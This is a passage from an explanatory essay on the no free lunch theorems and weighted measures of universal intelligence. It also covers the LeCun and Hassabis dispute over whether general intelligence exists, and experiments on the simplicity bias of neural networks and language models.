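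Majumdar adds that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy the property, but the theorem offered in support doesn't establish this. If an agent must succeed on 95 percent of the weight and currently fails only on tasks with no weight, more than 5 percent of the weight has to move before it falls short. A tiny shift can make an agent fall short only if it is already close to the threshold. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, moving a tenth of the weight can change the difference between two agents' average scores by at most 0.2, so a larger lead survives. In the example, A leads by 0.05 at w = 1/2, and moving about 6 percent of the weight would erase that lead. At w = 1, more than half of the weight would have to move.

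An overall score also depends on the units of reward chosen for each environment. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that Legg and Hutter's weighted sum requires environments to be comparable enough to add up. In that sum, the units of reward act like weights. If the rewards in the second environment were half as large, A would score 0.1 there and B 0.3, and the tie would move from w = 4/9 to w = 2/7. Legg and Hutter's rule that total reward never exceeds 1 limits how far the units can vary, but it allows changes like this one.

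### Mixing the two agents

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies mixtures of agents, which in effect pick one agent at random at the start and behave like it throughout. In every environment, a mixture's expected score is the average of the original agents' expected scores, weighted by each agent's chance of being picked. So however the environments are weighted, a mixture of A and B can at best equal the better of the two.

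An agent that plays as A with probability 2/9 and as B with probability 7/9 scores 0.51 in both environments, so its overall score is the same whatever the weights. This is also the lowest value in the table's fourth column. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with finitely many environments and rounds, the highest score an agent can guarantee under every weighting always equals the lowest value of the best achievable score across all weightings.

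That guaranteed score depends entirely on which environments are on the list, even though it looks like a maximum that needs no weights. The worst weighting for any agent puts all the weight on the environment where it does worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a single environment in which all rewards are zero reduces the guaranteed score to zero. Every agent then has the same guaranteed score, so the score can't rank them.

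### The shape of the ceiling

The ceiling is the highest average score any agent can reach under a given environment weighting:

C(w) = max over all agents π of Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

For each agent, the sum is a linear function of the weights, like the two straight lines for A and B. The ceiling at each choice of weights is the largest value among these functions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that, for any choice of weights, some agent that never acts at random reaches the ceiling. If the numbers of actions, observations and rounds are finite, there are only finitely many such agents, so the ceiling consists of flat pieces that meet where the best agent changes.

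It follows that the ceiling is convex, which means that the ceiling for a blend of two weightings is never higher than the same blend of their two ceilings. For example, under the weighting halfway between two others, the best agent's score is the average of its scores under those two. Neither of those scores can be above the ceiling for its own weighting, so the halfway ceiling is at most the average of the other two ceilings.

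There is also an upper bound. In each single environment, some agent gets the best possible score, and the ceiling can never exceed the weighted average of these best scores:

C(w) ≤ Σ w(μ) · max over π of V(π, μ)

The right-hand side is the average an agent could achieve if someone told it at the start which environment it was in. The gap between the two sides is how much lower the best achievable average is without that information. If A and B were the only agents, the gap would be zero when one environment had all the weight, and it would peak at 0.22 at w = 4/9.

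How much an agent loses by not knowing its environment depends on what it can find out in time. In the coin game, with fair and loaded coins weighted equally, a player who knows which coins are in use averages 57 cents a round. A player who doesn't know can average at most 44.5 cents in the first round, by guessing two heads. In the second round, the best rule is to guess two if both coins landed heads the first time and one otherwise, which averages about 48 cents. With more rounds, the best average approaches 57 cents. But in Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, no amount of observation lets a player give the best thirteenth answer in both the harmless and the lethal version.

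Under Hibbard's weighting, no agent can make up for not knowing its environment at the start. In the 16 lever machines, a player who knew the machine would average 0.75, because at least one of the two levers gives a reward in three cases out of four. With ten levers in each state, such a player would average 0.999. In both cases, an agent that doesn't know the machine can average at most 0.5, the same as pulling levers at random. Intelligence still has a maximum under this weighting, and every agent reaches it.

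Averaging over many environments still leaves the maximum dependent on a single one. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every weighted average of performance across environments equals performance in one particular environment. This combined environment starts by selecting one of the original environments at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then behaves like that one. An agent's expected score in it is therefore the agent's weighted average over the originals. Choosing the weights amounts to choosing an environment, and the maximum is the best score possible in that environment.

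### When the weights make no difference

Some comparisons come out the same under every weighting. An agent C that scores 0.5 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second does worse than A in both, so A ranks above C whatever the weights. In general, if one agent scores at least as high as another in every environment that has positive weight, no reweighting among those environments can put the other agent ahead, because each term in the first agent's sum is at least as large. The first agent is then said to dominate the second.

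If each of two agents does better than the other in some environment, putting enough weight on one environment or the other reverses their order. B and C are such a pair, and they tie at w = 5/6. From best to worst, the three agents rank B, A, C when w is below 4/9; A, B, C when w is between 4/9 and 5/6; and A, C, B when w is above 5/6. The other three of the six possible orders place C above A, which can't happen because A dominates C. Dominance also avoids the problem of units, because it compares scores only within the same environment.

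An agent that outscored all others in every environment would rank first under any weighting, but the maximum score could still depend on the weights. Suppose an agent D scores 0.95 in one environment and 0.65 in the other. It beats A, B and C whatever the weights, but its overall score can lie anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95.

One agent can be the best in every environment if it can tell the environments apart before they require different actions. A chessboard and a Go board look different from the start, so an agent with enough computation can play each game as well as a specialist. But if two environments look the same up to the point where they reward different actions, no agent can be the best in both.

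If every computable environment has weight, such conflicts are unavoidable. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent then does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Given an agent and a supposedly superior rival, they construct an environment that treats both the same until their actions first differ, then gives the original agent full reward and the rival none. A ranking can therefore hold under every weighting only if the set of environments is narrower. Whether two actual AI models each do better than the other on some of the tasks people give them is an empirical question.

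## The view that no intelligence is general

Some researchers conclude from the no free lunch theorems that general intelligence is impossible, for people as well as machines. Bruce Edmonds argued in *The Social Embedding of Intelligence* (2009) that intelligence essentially involves learning, and that no way of learning is best for all possible problems, so no intelligence can be universal. He still defended the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, as a test of one particular kind of intelligence. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012), which he wrote with Carlos Gershenson, describes it as a check for human intelligence rather than "any putative general intelligence".

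Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "universal" means. If a universal intelligence has to do well on every problem, the worst-case theorem rules it out, however the problems are weighted. If it only needs the highest average score, Edmonds has to assume that all problems count equally, which they don't in Legg and Hutter's measure.

### Humans as specialists

Humans seem general because an average adult can do many things and because humanity can train somebody for almost any job. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, consider both reasons circular because they measure generality by what humans can do. In their view, evolution fitted people to the tasks on which survival depended, and people overlook other tasks because they can't perceive their own blind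 spots.

Their main example is chess. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, yet it isn't very hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which many animals do better than any human can.

These examples show that people score far below the best possible on some tasks. They are weaker evidence that people are specialized, because an agent could be mediocre at everything and still be general. The program that beats Carlsen may be unable to do anything except play chess, and echolocation depends on ears and vocal organs as well as intelligence. The comparison also depends on what counts as the agent, since Carlsen with a laptop can play as well as the laptop. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that humans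 with computers, or in organizations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but argues that these combinations have their own blind spots.

LeCun gave a more telling example in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. He imagined cutting them in infancy and inserting a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. He was certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which helps as long as neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the image. The device would scatter those parts across the cortex.

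The theorem about closed sets involves this kind of reshuffling. If every order of the fibres were equally likely, connecting neighbours would work no better than connecting fibres at random. The wiring is therefore an inductive bias, and it works because the world has a particular structure.

A different learner could cope with both arrangements. The device destroys no information, and fibres from neighbouring points in the image would still tend to be active together, so the learner could use these coincidences to reconstruct the original layout. Recording the correct order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, or a little over two megabytes. The learner would probably need more experience than the visual cortex does with normal images.

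### Counting functions

LeCun's other argument in the interview relies on counting functions. Suppose each nerve fibre is either active or inactive, and the task is to say whether a certain pattern is present. An input of n bits can take 2^n forms, and a yes-or-no function gives an answer for each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. A system whose behaviour depends on b bits of parameters can express at most 2^b of them, one for each setting of the parameters. For five bits of input there are 2^32 functions, or about 4.3 billion. A system with 20 bits of parameters can express at most about a million of these, or one in 4,096.

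For a million fibres, LeCun put the number of functions at 2^1,000,000. That is actually the number of possible inputs. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which strengthens his point. He concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions and that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

A system needs at least 2^n bits of parameters to express every function of n bits, so each additional input bit doubles the requirement. The table shows this growth for black-and-white pictures.

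| Input | Bits of input | Bits of parameters needed to express every function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 picture | 4 | 16 |
| 5 × 5 picture | 25 | 34 million |
| 7 × 7 picture | 49 | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| 8 × 8 picture | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 18 × 18 picture | 324 | 3.4 × 10^97 |
| One optic nerve | 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 |

Suppose a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 100 bits to describe, or 10^16 bits in total. It could have enough parameters to represent every function of a 7 × 7 picture, but not of an 8 × 8 picture. The exact figure hardly matters, because a brain a thousand times as large could handle only about ten more bits of input.

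The count applies to everything else too. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which isn't enough to express every function of an 18 × 18 picture. If being general means being able to express every function, then no physical system is general or close to it. But this standard doesn't distinguish a person from a thermostat, and people who call humans general usually mean to make that kind of distinction. The count also allows one system to be better than another at everything, since a larger system may express all the functions that a smaller one can, and more.

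The count also doesn't show that any of the missing functions matter. Each function amounts to a string of 2^n answers, and almost no such string has a description much shorter than itself. For a typical function of an 8 × 8 picture, the only way to state the task is more or less to list all 18 quintillion answers, so no one could set the task or check whether somebody had done it correctly.

The tasks that people can describe are far fewer. A description of a million characters, at eight bits per character, takes up eight million bits, so there are fewer than 2^8,000,001 tasks with descriptions of that length or less. A system with 10^16 bits of parameters has up to 2^(10^16) settings, which is vastly more. The count therefore doesn't rule out that a brain could express every yes-or-no task anyone will ever put into words, but it doesn't prove this either, because the brain's settings may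 cover the wrong functions. The count also doesn't measure how much computation a task requires, which can be enormous even when the description is short. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and so does a program that would play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it.

LeCun responds to the objection that the missing functions don't matter. He thinks people can't judge what they are missing because they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. His example is a gas, which physicists describe with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, ignoring almost all the information about the positions and velocities of its molecules. They treat the energy in this unobserved motion as heat, but the motion might have a strong structure that humans aren't wired to perceive.

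The gas may contain structure that humans can't detect, and no search can prove that data contain no pattern. But this possibility isn't evidence that the structure exists, and the number of possible functions doesn't make it more likely, because a typical function has no structure to miss. The example would support LeCun's view if another kind of agent could predict or control something in the gas that humans can't. The gap in human ability would then matter, and someone could demonstrate it.

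### The appeal to Turing machines

The disagreement became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans' sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He said humans are weak at chess because their brains lack the speed and memory to explore possible sequences of moves.

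Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any practical, finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", as a Turing machine could. He thinks human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. He was also impressed that humans had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

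Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and they interpret Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

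The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a wide range of remarkable things. Much of the dispute is over whether "general" should describe what a system could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has. The second is more relevant for ranking actual agents, because a person who would play perfect chess after a trillion years of thought still loses games played under normal time limits.

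However, the appeal to Turing machines would not fully succeed even with more time and memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, but someone has to supply the program. In the puzzle with 19 inputs, it can compute both the rule f(x) = x and the contrived alternative that fits the same three observations, but this doesn't help it choose between them. The theorem for learners concerns that choice, and it holds however much computing power a learner has.

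More data doesn't always help either. For any program that predicts the next binary digit of a sequence and always gives an answer, a second program can run the first on the digits so far and output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the first program gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time or data it has. The forum post *General intelligence test* uses the same idea to argue that truly general intelligence is impossible, because a smarter being could always design an environment that penalizes a particular algorithm.

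So no single program can learn everything computable. Hassabis's claim is true if it means that a general architecture could perform any computable task given the right program, but most of learning is finding that program. The construction defeats only one predictor at a time, though, and a predictor that always gave the opposite of the first one's answers would get every digit of the sequence right. The construction also doesn't show how often a learner would meet such a sequence without an opponent who had studied the learner.

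### Finite resources and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a definition of artificial general intelligence is infeasible if it covers everything computable. They cite the no free lunch theorem and give an argument that they present as a restatement of it. An approach that uses finite energy on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second approach's energy per task approaches zero.

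The argument about energy needs premises of its own, because the no free lunch theorems don't involve energy. When all problems are weighted equally, two optimizers tie even if both have unlimited computing power. Energy could also run short in a world where one learner was clearly the best.

One assumption is that each task needs its own share of the energy, but many tasks don't. A child who has learned column addition can add any two whole numbers, and there are infinitely many such sums. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share an underlying structure. It can also hurt if the tasks compete for capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Which effect is stronger depends on the tasks, so the question can't be settled by logic alone.

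Another premise is that an agent has to do well on every task, however little it counts. Suppose the first task has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on forever. The first seven tasks carry more than 99 percent of the total weight, so an agent that ignored all the others would lose less than one percentage point from its average score. Whenever the weights on an endless list of tasks add up to 1, some finite set of the tasks carries at least 99 percent of the weight. That set could be far too large for any real agent to handle, but the agent wouldn't have to divide its energy among infinitely many tasks.

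Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence as infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments. But universal intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across those environments, so an agent can have a score without being strong in all of them. An unreachable maximum would be a problem for someone trying to build the most intelligent possible agent, but the scale can still rank agents if none of them reaches the maximum.

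Even when tasks have nothing in common, limited resources don't always favour specialists. Suppose two tasks count equally, and an agent that devotes a share x of its resources to a task scores √x on it. A specialist scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5. A generalist that divides its resources evenly scores about 0.71 on each. With 100 equally weighted tasks, the specialist averages 0.01 and the generalist 0.1. Both averages approach zero as tasks are added, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but the generalist's stays higher. This result depends on how scores rise with resources. If they rose in direct proportion, the two averages would be equal, and if the first half of the resources achieved very little, the specialist's would be higher.

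The best specialist never does worse on its own task than a generalist with the same resources, because it could do whatever the generalist does there. Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a successful specialist. They doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match AlphaFold on proteins, unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each task to a separate part of the system.

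That exception weakens the case against general agents. A protein specialist and a laundry specialist, with a switch that chooses between them, form a single agent. It needs enough memory to hold both specialists and the switch, and it can score as high as each specialist on that specialist's task. Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that engineers should build AI systems from specialized parts, but such a system could still be general in the sense that matters for a ranking.

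### Adaptation to tasks that matter

Goldfeder and colleagues assess seven published definitions of general intelligence. They call four inconsistent, mostly because these take human abilities or economically valuable work as the standard and so aren't general. They reject two, including Legg and Hutter's, as infeasible, and one because nobody could tell whether a system met it. They propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

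The first half of this definition doesn't require weighting the tasks, because a system that learned to exceed humans at every human task would rank above them under any weighting. For the second half, someone has to decide which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues leave utility undefined, though they mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions. They consider the choice largely independent of their argument.

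But the choice of weights matters when each of two systems learns some things faster than the other, because changing the weights can then change which one learns faster on average, as it did with agents A and B.

The theorems also apply to measures of how fast a system learns, rather than what it can already do. Ebtekar and colleagues' result on sequences of problems covers learning how to learn. If all sequences count equally, experience with earlier problems doesn't help with the next one. A system can be better than others at adapting to new tasks only if the tasks that count have something in common with those it has met before, or with the assumptions built into it. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their goal to useful tasks, so they rely on those tasks having such a common structure.

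## The view that real environments are too structured for the theorems to matter

Many researchers accept the no free lunch theorems as mathematics but deny that they matter for intelligence in the real world. The theorems weight all possible functions equally, and almost all of those functions are patternless. The real world has many patterns, so an average over all possible functions is a poor guide to how well a learner performs there.

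The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains this with dice in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. The theorem applies to a function whose outputs come from rolling a die once for each input. Byrnes argues that carrying out plans or inventing technology is very different from guessing die rolls, so the theorem has almost nothing to do with artificial general intelligence. He imagines an AI that produces an original scientific paper every few minutes, in every field, and points out that the theorem doesn't rule it out.

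The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* takes the same view. One commenter adds that intelligence is well defined under a reasonable weighting, by which the language model GPT-3, for example, is smarter than its predecessor GPT-2. That may be true of these two models, but two reasonable weightings could still rank other agents differently, as happened with agents A and B.

The argument also needs evidence that real problems have patterns that learners can use. Goldblum and colleagues supply the most detailed evidence.

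### How a trained model compresses labels

They first checked that ordinary data are compressible. A standard program compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the code for decompression. If all datasets of the same size were equally likely, the probability of compressing one this much would have more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. The order of the data accounts for much of the saving, because after random shuffling the same data compressed only to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Part of the saving could still come from wasteful file formats.

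A learner usually has to predict only labels, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the photographs, and a sender who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A classifier p gives each possible label a probability. With a technique called arithmetic coding, a label that the classifier considers to have probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so labels it expects are cheap to send. The receiver also needs the classifier in order to decode the message. For n inputs X with labels Y, this gives an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels for someone who has the inputs:

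K(Y|X) ≤ Σ log₂(1/p(yᵢ|xᵢ)) + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest description of the classifier. The next term is the extra length needed to mark where that description ends, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 10,000 bits to list. A classifier that always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, and is right 90 percent of the time, encodes them in about 4,690 bits. If its own description takes 3,000 bits, the total is about 7,700 bits, ignoring c. With only 1,000 labels, the total is about 3,500 bits, which is more than the 1,000 bits needed to list them. The description doesn't get longer as labels are added, so a classifier whose probabilities are better than random guessing compresses the labels if there are enough of them.

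Goldblum and colleagues then reverse the argument to prove their own no free lunch theorem. Suppose the labels come uniformly at random from C classes. Such labels are almost certainly incompressible, so a classifier with a short description can't predict them well. The theorem measures prediction by the cross-entropy CE(p), which is the average of ln(1/p(yᵢ|xᵢ)) and equals ln C for a classifier that gives all labels the same probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

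CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. For example, the chance that a classifier with a 3,000-bit description matches more than about 53 percent of a million random yes-or-no labels is at most one in a million. With a billion labels, the threshold for the same chance falls to about 50.1 percent.

Wolpert's theorem covers only unseen inputs, whereas this one also covers the labels a classifier was trained on. That requires a limit on the classifier's size, because a classifier with a description as long as the list of labels could contain the list.

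### Labels in tables and photographs

To apply the first inequality to real labels, Goldblum and colleagues needed networks with short descriptions, so they let the weights vary in only 250 to 5,000 directions during training and rounded the results. They trained small networks to classify the rows of tables from OpenML, a public collection. Before training, they removed rows until all classes were equally common, because otherwise always guessing the most common class would already compress the labels. On most of the tables, the total was well below the size of a direct list of the labels.

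Nine-layer image networks did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Listing the labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 takes about 21 kilobytes, while the code for the network and the decompression takes about 2.5 kilobytes.

A second experiment gave image networks data that don't suit them. These networks assume that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues turned the rows of tables into pictures, with one pixel for each feature, for tasks such as predicting whether a flight will be delayed. Neighbouring pixels then had no particular connection, much as in LeCun's thought experiment with the scattered nerve fibres. The networks still classified well, and most of their performance followed from a guarantee that depends only on simplicity.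 With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the trained network's description. If K is 3,000 bits and there are 100,000 training examples, the error on new examples is at most about 10 percentage points higher than the training error, with 95 percent confidence.

The guarantee is compatible with the no free lunch theorems because it limits only the gap between the two errors, not the errors themselves. On random yes-or-no labels, a network with a short description would have a training error close to 50 percent, so a small gap would be useless. The experiment is also consistent with LeCun's prediction that the child would never see as well as other people, since Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that image networks do as well on tables as networks designed for tables. But the image networks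 evidently have a general preference for simple rules as well as their special assumptions about pixels, and this preference is useful even where those assumptions are false.

All of these datasets come from public collections, and people mostly collect data where they expect to be able to predict something. The results are therefore better evidence about the problems that researchers choose than about environments in general. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove mathematically what real datasets are like.

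### One learner instead of two

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose a suitable learner for each problem. They are replying to a common argument from the no free lunch theorems that a person has to choose. If the program tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples set aside for testing them and keeps the best, the same kind of guarantee gives more than 99 percent confidence that the model's error on new examples will be at most 3.4 percentage points higher than its error on those 20,000.

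They also combined two image networks into one. GoogLeNet is small and does well on small image collections, while the larger ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The combined model averages their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, so it relies on it only where this clearly improves the fit. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

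| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

Whether GoogLeNet or ViT-B/16 ranks higher depends on how much weight ImageNet gets. The combined model matches the better of the two on two datasets but loses three points on CIFAR-100. A combination with a different large network, Swin-B, comes within half a point of the better network on all three. So at least some of the conflicts that make rankings depend on the weights disappear when a single learner can use both methods.

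### Language models and simple sequences

Structure in the data helps only learners whose inductive bias suits it. To test whether language models prefer simple sequences, Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from short formulas that applied addition, multiplication and whole-number division to the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produced it, up to a size of seven.

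The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did, and it needed fewer digits to predict with high confidence how they continued. But GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of human text, in which simple sequences are common, so it could have learned this preference from the data.

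The researchers therefore also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights, which generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols. The researchers defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained models also produced simple sequences far more often than coin tosses would. They continued simple sequences correctly more than half the time, although their average accuracy over all 1,024 sequences has to be exactly one half.

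A further test used 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source. The average complexity was 98.36 for random sequences, about 98.0 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The difference between untrained models and chance is statistically certain but small, so training accounts for nearly all of the preference for low complexity in this test. Even so, a strong bias could produce this small difference. If four in every thousand sequences consisted of a single repeated symbol, the average would fall by about as much, and coin tosses would practically never produce such a sequence.

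### Weakening the preference on purpose

These tests don't show whether networks learn well because they are biased toward simple functions or because of some other property. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, investigated this by varying the strength of the bias.

Their networks learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard method could compress its 128 answers. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, but this bias weakened when the weights were drawn from a wider range.

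They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors on simple functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Mingard and colleagues note that the three learners would perform equally well on average over all functions.

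Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so there are about 2^100, or 10^30, times as many functions with complexity 120 as with complexity 20. If each simple function were only 10^25 times as likely as each complex one, a random draw would still almost always be complex. In the networks with the stronger preference, a function's probability roughly halved with each additional bit, which cancelled the doubling.

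*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also compared networks trained in the usual way with randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. Both methods produced particular functions with similar probabilities. The preference therefore seems to come mainly from how the network turns weights into functions, and less from the training method.

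### What remains unexplained

A function of seven inputs is tiny compared with what a language model learns, and researchers don't yet know why larger networks tend toward simple functions or how far this tendency extends. Ebtekar and colleagues review several partial explanations. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that an unexpectedly large share of the possible weights of a wide network give functions that a much narrower network could compute. Narrow networks are closely related to small circuits, so randomly chosen weights tend to give functions with small circuits. In 2026, Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It isn't clear whether practical training methods keep that measure small, or whether a tendency toward small circuits is also a tendency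 toward short programs.

Training on simple data can't fully explain why a network predicts well on new inputs. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs until it approximated Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a mixture of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. It also predicted well on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that training data alone place no constraint on a network's answers to new inputs, so the network must have had a suitable bias before training.

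Simplicity can also mislead a learner. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. For example, a network might recognize cows by the grass around them and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Held-out examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake, since most of those cows would be on grass too. The experiments by Goldblum and by Mingard and their colleagues used test examples from the same source as the training examples, so they don't measure how often this happens.

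### Short programs with unpredictable output

Goldblum and colleagues' theorem implies that no learner of limited size can learn a large set of incompressible labels, but it doesn't imply that learners can learn compressible ones. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Cryptographers believe, though they haven't proved it, that some generators produce strings that no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. If they are right, a short program with a 256-bit seed could produce a billion digits that are extremely compressible but that an efficient learner without the seed could predict practically no better than coin tosses. An environment built from such strings would have low Kolmogorov complexity, but such a learner would have practically no chance of learning it.

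*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the paper by Goldblum and colleagues, responds to this problem with a measure of structure that takes computing time into account. The measure considers all programs that predict the data within a given time limit and selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the length of the data when encoded with its predictions. The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that such a learner can only treat as random.

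Finzi and colleagues prove that, for learners limited to efficient programs, n digits from a secure pseudorandom generator have entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most c + nε. Here c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage an efficient program can have in telling the digits from random ones. Nearly all of the string therefore counts as random rather than as structure, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is barely more than the length of the seed.

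Defenders of the structured-world view can accept this and make a stronger claim, that real data contain structure that actual learners can find. The experiments on labels support this claim, because trained networks compressed the labels. The networks could not have compressed pseudorandom labels, even if a short program had generated them. But structure measured this way depends partly on the learner. The same data can look random to one agent and full of patterns to another with more computing time.

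### Wolpert's reading of his theorems

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) objects that he uses equal weighting as a mathematical tool for comparing learners, and that his critics mistake it for a belief that all functions are equally likely in reality. He argues that unequal weights can favour any learner, so someone who recommends a learner has to argue for particular weights and not just point out that the real ones are unequal.

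Structure alone doesn't determine which learner does better, because two highly structured worlds can favour opposite learners. Suppose there are four inputs with yes-or-no values, and a learner has observed two of them. In one world, all four values are always the same, so a learner that predicts the more common of the observed values is always right. In another world, exactly two of the four values are yes. If both observed values are yes, the other two must be no, so the same learner gets both wrong. Averaged over all such arrangements, it is right one third of the time, and a learner that predicts the opposite is right two thirds of the time.

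Wolpert compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation on the same pair of learners. In the uniform world, cross-validation chooses the first learner and anti-cross-validation chooses the second. He shows that other weights must exist under which anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse. The card world is an example, since cross-validation is right one third of the time there and anti-cross-validation is right two thirds of the time.

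Wolpert loosely summarizes the theorems as showing that as many weightings favour one learner as favour another. Defenders can answer that this counts all weightings equally, which again gives every function the same average weight. Anyone who rejects equal weights for functions has the same reason to reject them for weightings. Defenders also argue for weightings that favour functions with short descriptions. Wolpert responds that such work assumes one weighting and is therefore entirely consistent with his theorems. He is right about the mathematics, but Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that the assumption fits real data.

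If the evidence that real environments are structured is good enough, learners no longer tie. But their ranking and the ceiling on their performance then depend on how the actual world weights environments, and both could be different in a world of card decks.

Wolpert also argues that guarantees like the one for image networks on tables don't justify preferring one learner under every weighting of the possible functions. Such guarantees hold for any fixed function, averaged over the training data that might have come up. But when a learner is used, the data are given and the function is unknown. The guarantees also count inputs that were in the training data. Turning them into statements about unseen inputs, given the data at hand, requires a weighting. This objection limits what the guarantee can prove, but it doesn't affect the errors that Goldblum and colleagues measured on new examples.

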